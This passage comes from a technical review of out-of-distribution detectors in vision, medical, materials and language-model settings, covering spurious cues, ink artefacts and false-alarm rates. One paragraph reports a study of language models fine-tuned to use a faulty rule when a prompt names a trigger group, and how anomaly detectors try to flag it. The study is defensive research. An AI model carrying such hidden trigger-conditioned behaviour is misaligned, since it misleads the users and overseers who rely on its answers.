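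CAPS had the highest AUROC of 13 methods on retinal scans (0.937) and tissue slides (0.953). On Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, its AUROC was 0.796, below the Mahalanobis score's 0.841. Chhetri and colleagues suspect that Kvasir's 2,400 training images were too few to learn good concepts, even though they had pretrained the SAE on a larger collection.

### Do the concepts suffice to explain the detector?

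Naming a few active concepts doesn't show that they account for a detector's decisions. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, proposed a way to measure this. They project a layer's features onto a small set of concept directions, reconstruct the features from those projections alone, and run the rest of the classifier and the detector on the reconstruction. Detection completeness compares the result with the original detector:

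$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

Each $A$ is an AUROC. If the original detector has 0.90 and the reconstruction gives 0.86, the completeness is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9.

Choi and colleagues used a classifier of 50 kinds of animal and treated photographs of places as OOD. They first learned concepts that only had to reproduce the classifier's predictions. They then added terms to the training objective that rewarded reproducing the detector's scores and separating the inputs it accepts from those it flags.

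| Detector | Completeness, concepts for the classifier only | Completeness, concepts for both |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The first set of concepts recovered at least 97.7% of the classifier's advantage over random guessing, so concepts that explain a classifier's predictions can still leave out much of what its detector uses. Labelled SAE units that fit an image may leave out just as much.

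The concepts also help to explain individual errors. The classifier labelled one photograph of a place as a collie, and the energy detector accepted it because it scored as high on "furry dog skin" as real collies do. Choi and colleagues consider the mistake understandable because the photograph did contain something furry. For images labelled "dolphin", one of the two most important concepts was the wavy surface of the sea. They present this as matching human intuition, but Ahmed and Courville's argument implies that an object recogniser should not depend on the surroundings. A detector that relies on the sea could reject a dolphin in a tank and accept an unknown animal at sea.

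High completeness does not mean a detector is good, because a set of concepts can fully reproduce a detector that relies on backgrounds. The method also needs OOD images to learn the concepts.

Another approach is to choose the concepts before building the detector. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) combines existing detectors with a probabilistic model of logical constraints on concepts that people can understand. For traffic signs, a constraint might be that every stop sign is red and octagonal. The constraints make the reasons for a decision explicit, but the system still has to recognise the concepts correctly in unfamiliar images.

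### Detectors on language-model activations

Most evidence on readable features in OOD detection comes from vision. The language-model studies below used models with at most nine billion parameters. Some of them define OOD by topic or behaviour, because the pretraining data are too broad for researchers to know what a model has never encountered.

In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) found that the detection method was a clear bottleneck. The study used nine numbers to summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer, and treated ordinary posts as ID and hateful ones as OOD. A linear classifier trained on these numbers with labels had an AUROC of 0.644, but a Mahalanobis-type distance on the same numbers had an AUROC of 0.444, so it tended to score hateful posts as more familiar than ordinary ones.

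A group's average squared distance from the ID centre is the squared distance of the group's own centre from the ID centre plus the spread of its members around their own centre. The first part was 0.38 higher for hateful posts than for ordinary posts, but the second was 2.08 lower. The hateful posts therefore had a lower average squared distance, because they were more tightly clustered. When Saghir artificially gave the two groups equal spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545. The same adjustment made detection of spam messages worse, so it is not a general fix.

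Text length can also make a detector seem better than it is. One score's AUROC for separating spam from ordinary messages fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when Saghir matched the two groups by length. The reversed ranking depended on the task. The distance score ranked spam and jailbreak prompts (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards) in the intended direction, and none of ten further comparisons showed a clear reversal.

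Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not improve detection in Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to flag use of the faulty rule on harder questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Mahalanobis score on raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.741. Counting the SAE features that had never been active on the easy questions gave 0.737. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the SAE features seem to have separated the answers in almost the same way as the raw activations.

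Both did well on arithmetic and much worse elsewhere. The Llama detectors averaged 0.528 on judging the sentiment of a text, although the model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues had trained the SAEs on the base model, before fine-tuning, so the codes may have missed features that fine-tuning added.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, had more success with sparse features. They recorded the ten most active SAE features at each layer of Gemma-2 and, using ID texts alone, estimated how often each feature in one layer leads to each feature in the next. A text with many improbable transitions counts as OOD. They compared this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text becomes after fine-tuning the model on ID texts. The AUROCs for the 2B model were:

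| ID texts | OOD texts | SAE transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| One news topic (AG News, average of four) | The other topics | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Five kinds of request (SNIPS) | Two other kinds | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Requests outside them | 0.739 | 0.866 |

Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the weak result on CLINC150 to SAE features that are too coarse to distinguish so many kinds of request. But their method keeps only ten features per layer and ignores how active they are, so the score may have lost differences that the full codes contain. A supervised probe trained on the full codes could show which explanation is right.

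They also report that a similar detector on raw activations averaged 0.753 on AG News, compared with 0.912 on SAE features. That detector kept only the positions of the 32 largest activations, which discards much of the information in a dense vector. When Johnston and colleagues used the full raw activations, the advantage of sparse features disappeared.

To explain the detector's mistakes, Shaheen and Mendelson looked up labels for the features active in OOD texts that it had accepted. Many of these texts fit both the ID and OOD topics. When business news was ID, for example, the detector accepted a technology story about a computer maker's quarterly loss, and the active features had labels about acquisitions and financial reporting.

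However, the listed transitions cannot explain why the anomaly score was low, because the researchers chose those with the lowest probability, which raise the score. One feature listed for a story about Microsoft's instant-messaging software also had a label that plainly didn't fit the text, "terms related to electron interactions and superconductivity".

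## Undetected failures in medical and scientific use

A detector's mistakes do the most harm on inputs that the classifier also gets wrong. A post-hoc detector uses the features of the network it checks, so one fault in the encoder can cause both failures. Developers who assume the two fail independently may therefore underestimate how often they fail together.

### Why the two failures coincide

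A classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, and has learned to rely partly on the background, might be given a photograph of a lake with no bird in it.

1. The encoder responds to the water, so the photograph's features lie close to those of waterbirds.
2. The final layer turns these features into a high logit for "waterbird", and the softmax probability is close to 1.
3. The detector measures how far the same features lie from the training features. The distance is small, so it accepts the photograph.
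4. The system reports a waterbird with high confidence, and nobody reviews the result.

Now suppose that a classifier errs on 40% of shifted inputs and its detector misses 25% of them. The rate of undetected failures is

$$P(\text{accepted and wrong}) = P(\text{accepted}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})$$

and the last factor depends on how the two kinds of failure are related. For 100 shifted inputs:

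| Relation between the failures | Accepted, wrong | Accepted, right | Flagged, wrong | Flagged, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Every missed input is also misclassified | 25 | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| No missed input is misclassified | 0 | 25 | 40 | 35 |

The detector misses 25 inputs in every row, so all three systems would score the same on an ordinary OOD benchmark. Under semantic shift, only the reasoning in the second row applies, because the classifier can't output the correct class. Every prediction is therefore wrong, and every missed input is an undetected failure.

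Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how much a feature-based score overlaps with the classifier's confidence, measured by maximum softmax probability (MSP). They used the scores to try to separate ImageNet classifiers' correct predictions from wrong ones. Comparing each image only with training images of its predicted class, rather than with all training images, raised the feature score's AUROC by 5.6 points. When they combined the feature score with MSP, the same change added only about 0.2 points, because MSP already contained most of the information behind the gain.

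The overlap is incomplete. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, removes the 512 main directions of feature space, uses the remaining directions to measure an image's distance from training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with MSP. It matched or improved on MSP in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images, but the gains were sometimes tiny. Two vision transformers with the same architecture but different fine-tuning gained 0.42 and 0.08 points. A second score on the same encoder can therefore add some information, but it is far from an independent safeguard.

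### Spurious cues

The lake photograph comes from a real experiment. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines pictures of birds with water or land backgrounds. They varied the share of training birds that appeared on the matching background, then tested the classifier on scenes without birds and on unrelated pictures. These are FPR95 values for the energy score:

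| Birds on the matching background | Scenes without birds | iSUN (other scenes) | LSUN (other scenes) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 57.4% | 52.7% | 43.9% |

The classifier labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. It evidently based these labels on the background, using the type of bird that usually appears with it.

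Ming and colleagues conclude that spurious correlation severely worsens detection. For the empty scenes, the table supports this less strongly than it seems to. At 50% correlation, the background carries no information about the class, yet the detector already accepted 59.9% of the empty scenes. Much of the difficulty must come from their resemblance to the training backgrounds. The further rise of about 14 points is close to the standard deviation of 12 to 13 points between the four training runs. The effect on unrelated pictures is clearer, since FPR95 on iSUN nearly tripled.

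Distance-based scores helped with unrelated pictures but not with empty scenes. At 70%, the Mahalanobis score lowered the average FPR95 on unrelated pictures from 37.4% to 0.8%, but it still accepted 69.4% of empty scenes. A test on faces gave a similar result. The classifier distinguished grey hair from other hair, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people in its training data were men. It classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, and the energy score accepted 71.3% of them as familiar.

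Later papers disagree about what causes these failures. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) attributes them to the detectors' sensitivity to spurious features of the training data. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning the encoder is part of the problem. With a pretrained ResNet-50 that they did not fine-tune, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.986 on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. In the experiments on narrow datasets, fine-tuning also made DINOv2 features worse at revealing other domains.

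Avoiding fine-tuning did not solve the problem for faces. The nearest-neighbour score reached only 0.545 on bald men, although the dataset's noisy labels may account for some of this. Zohrabi and colleagues improved the result to 0.616 with SPROD, which gives unusual members of a class their own reference point:

1. Compute the mean feature vector of each class, and classify every training image by the nearest mean.
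2. Within each class, group the misclassified images by the class they were mistaken for. A waterbird on land, for example, probably ends up in the group mistaken for landbirds.
3. Compute a mean for each group, reassign the images of the class to the nearest of its group means, and compute the means again.
4. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest group mean.

The mean for typical waterbirds then no longer has to represent waterbirds on land too. SPROD averaged 0.850 over five datasets, compared with 0.803 for nearest neighbours. SPROD needs no OOD examples, but it can use only the information the encoder provides.

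### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Medical photographs often contain marks, such as ink on the skin, that are not recorded in the metadata. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that many detectors catch such marks more easily when their colour is similar to that of the part of the picture that matters for the classifier's task. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

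The study, from February 2026, covers 40 detection methods and seven benchmarks, and the researchers labelled 11,355 images by the colour of their artefacts. Its main example is a classifier that separates malignant from benign skin lesions. It trained on images without ink, rulers or colour charts. For this classifier, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink, which resembles the lesions, than on black ink. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18, with all the dissimilar colours combined:

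| Score | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Red, orange or yellow charts | Green, blue, black or grey charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| ViM | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.652 | 0.640 |
| MSP | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |

A developer who tested only red ink would prefer the Mahalanobis score to MSP, but MSP did better on the other inks. Feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points on dissimilar colours across the real ink and chart images, while methods based on the classifier's output or last layer lost 1.5. However, the methods in the second group often scored lower to begin with. On colour charts, for instance, MSP was not far above chance with any colour.

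The result for red ink is based on only 22 images, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. Anthony and colleagues trained 25 networks and found a highly significant difference between red and green ink. The result therefore doesn't depend on one network, but those 22 photographs still may not be typical of red ink. The researchers also used the test results to choose the best-performing layer for each kind of artefact, and at some layers of the ResNet, red ink was no easier to detect with the Mahalanobis score than purple or black.

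Red and black marks might differ in size, shape or position as well as colour, so the researchers tested colour separately by recolouring the charts while keeping their texture. Turning the lesion-coloured charts black lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Colour therefore has some effect of its own, but much less than the gap between the inks suggests. The researchers did not recolour the ink itself. Recolouring the charts in either direction lowered the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC, so similarity to the lesion can't be the only thing that changed.

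An experiment on chest X-rays provides better causal evidence. The classifier was trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the OOD images contained a small added square. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, with an average drop in AUROC of 6.31% from the brightest to the darkest. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. With these, dark squares were easier to detect, and AUROC dropped by 4.28% from the darkest to the brightest. Since the squares were the same in both tests, the difference must come from the features the classifiers had learned.

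Two industrial benchmarks, of pills and metal nuts, support the same conclusion but add little evidence. They contain only 18 and 16 images with ink, respectively. The two inks on the nuts are almost equally far from the colour of the metal, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which one counts as similar.

Ink that the detector tends to miss can also cause wrong diagnoses. The classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink, which was harder to detect, and by 9 points on those with black ink. Across the ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly with the Mahalanobis score's AUROC (r = 0.39), but four colours are too few to establish much.

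Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour differences lie along high-variance directions because familiar lesions already vary a lot in colour. The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to differences along such directions, as the earlier two-feature example showed. The researchers measured how well each main direction of one layer separated similar from dissimilar colours, and found that directions with higher variance tended to separate them better (rank correlation 0.47).

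This can only be part of the explanation. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't divide by the variance, yet it lost 15.6 points between red and other inks, more than the 13.3 the Mahalanobis score lost.

The first remedy was to randomly vary the colours of the training images. Mild variation raised the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC on dissimilar ink from 0.701 to 0.773, but for some other methods it widened the gap or made lesion-coloured ink harder to detect. Strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

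The second remedy removes the five directions that respond most to artefact colour before computing the score. Anthony and colleagues chose the directions using colour charts and tested the result on ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 on dissimilar ink and barely changed on red ink. But removing ten directions lowered the AUROC to 0.594 on dissimilar ink and 0.537 on red ink. Another method, XOOD-M, got worse even with five removed. A developer needs OOD images with labelled colours to find the directions, and the next unfamiliar artefact may differ in something other than colour.

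### When materials predictions go wrong

Materials scientists use networks to screen large pools of candidate compounds, and they deliberately look for new compositions. An undetected failure can lead them to run costly simulations or experiments on a compound that lacks the predicted property. The scientists get little warning because the networks give no class probabilities.

In their MOOD benchmark, where many encoders kept no readable trace of the ID/OOD difference, Yu and colleagues also tested whether detectors work better when predictions get worse. For each combination of task, architecture and division of the materials, they compared a detector's AUROC with the growth in prediction error:

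$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10}\frac{\text{average error on OOD materials}}{\text{average error on ID materials}}$$

Errors were higher on the OOD materials in 153 of the 264 combinations. Among these, the equation explained 45% of the variation in AUROC for cosine similarity, but only 21% for the Mahalanobis-type score. The slope for cosine similarity was about 0.60, so a doubling of the error was associated with an AUROC about 0.18 higher.

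This is somewhat reassuring, because detectors tend to do worst where a miss does the least harm. In the other 111 combinations, the network predicted the supposedly unfamiliar materials at least as well as the familiar ones. One network's average error in refractive index was 0.50 on its ID materials and 0.16 on perovskites, a group it had not trained on, so a detector that accepts those perovskites does no harm. But even where errors rose, cosine similarity's average AUROC was just 0.549. A laboratory also can't use the equation to decide whether to trust a detector, because calculating the error requires the correct values.

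A more practical test is to let the system abstain on the inputs that look most unusual and measure the errors that remain. Yu and colleagues scored detectors on a scale where 0 matches abstaining at random and 1 matches an ideal rule that drops the largest errors first. Eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. If random abstention left an average error of 1.00 and the ideal rule left 0.40, the best detector would leave about 0.78. These results come from a single training seed.

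The best detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between random and ideal abstention, which is still better than their near-chance AUROCs would suggest. The two measures can differ because flagging an odd material from the familiar group doesn't raise a detector's AUROC, but abstaining on that material helps if the network predicts it badly.

### What happens when OOD inputs are rare

FPR95 doesn't reflect how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a system receives one million inputs, 1% of them OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs. It raises 49,500 false alarms, however well it detects OOD inputs.

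| FPR95 | OOD inputs accepted | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 5,300 | 4,700 | 49,500 | 8.7% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 49,500 | 16.8% |

With an FPR95 of 53%, staff would have to review between 11 and 12 flagged inputs for every one that is OOD, and 5,300 OOD inputs would still get through. Even if a detector caught every OOD input, five out of six alarms would be false. The developer can reduce false alarms by accepting more ID inputs, but this also lets in more OOD inputs.

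The number of undetected failures among the 5,300 OOD inputs the detector missed depends on the shift. If those inputs belong to new classes, all 5,300 are undetected failures. Suppose instead that the correct classes are still among the classifier's options and it misclassifies 40% of the 10,000 OOD inputs. There would be 2,120 undetected failures if the detector's misses were independent of the classifier's errors, and 4,000 if the detector missed every misclassified input.

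The colon-tissue classifier described earlier also had an FPR95 of 53% with MSP, but under the reverse definition, which is the share of ID images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. At that threshold, the system would miss 500 OOD inputs and raise 524,700 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be for OOD inputs.

### From datasets to deployed systems

All the experiments in this section use existing datasets rather than following a hospital or laboratory system in use. They show how undetected failures can arise, but not how often they do or how much harm results. The ink study comes closest to practice because its marks occur naturally in clinical photographs.

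Undetected failures are also hard to find afterwards because they raise no alarm, so someone has to check accepted predictions against the correct answers. In the example above, the system accepts 945,800 inputs, of which about 0.56% are OOD. A random audit of 1,000 accepted inputs would include five or six OOD inputs on average, which is enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure it well.

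Developers can check for feature collapse, the underlying fault, before deployment. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, wrote that almost no certification processes existed for deep learning in safety-critical uses, although the European aviation regulator had published a plan in 2020 that aimed for fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. Valentin proposed withholding one section of the training data, training the network on the rest, and checking that it doesn't map the withheld section onto familiar features. This test requires no outside OOD data, but a network could pass it and still collapse on inputs that differ from the training data in a way the withheld section doesn't represent.

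### Checks that do not share the encoder

A second encoder can preserve a difference that the classifier's encoder has lost. The domain filter described earlier relies on this. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, extends the idea to three encoders. For each one, Bhuyan trained diffusion models to estimate how likely an image's features are. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the AUROCs for one version of each were:

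| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

Each encoder was best at one kind of shift and clearly weaker at another. On familiar images, two scores from the same encoder had a rank correlation of about 0.92, while scores from different encoders had correlations between 0.17 and 0.39. This suggests that adding a second encoder provides more new information than adding a second score from the same encoder. But a safeguard depends on whether the encoders miss the same unfamiliar images, which these correlations don't measure.

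Bhuyan converts each score into the share of familiar images that look at least as unusual as the test image, then takes the smallest share. If the three shares are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.60, the combined value is 0.03, so a highly unusual score from one encoder is enough to flag the image. The combined detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 on four kinds of shift.

Bhuyan proves that, at the same threshold, this rule catches at least as many OOD inputs as the best single encoder, but it also raises more false alarms. If three independent checks each flag 5% of familiar images, together they flag $1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%$. To keep the total at 5%, each check may flag only about 1.7%, so the combination can catch fewer OOD inputs than the best encoder alone would at a 5% false-alarm rate. The combination also requires more computation, because the six added density models have 285 million parameters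 and the system must run all three encoders on every image.

Separate training alone does not make a check independent. In the ink study, Deep SVDD and foreign patch interpolation use their own networks instead of the classifier's, but they learned from the same skin images and also detected dissimilar colours less well. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that separate language models can make the same errors. The overlap varies so much between pairs that a dataset average doesn't predict it, so a developer would have to measure it for the particular pair of models.

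Of the 40 methods in the ink study, only a diffusion model that reconstructs the image itself lost no AUROC on dissimilar colours in any of the three skin-image tests. It was also very slow, taking 4,768 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 for the classifier and the Mahalanobis score together. A million images would take about 55 days on one processor instead of three and a half hours.

Some checks need no encoder. A materials database lists the elements in every compound, so a simple program can flag a compound with an element that was missing from the training data, even if the network's features don't record it. Yu and colleagues suggest running detectors directly on such descriptions of composition and structure, though they have not yet tested this. A rule like this takes almost no compute, but it catches only the differences that someone thought to include, and it needs a record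 like the list of elements, which doesn't exist for ink on a skin photograph.
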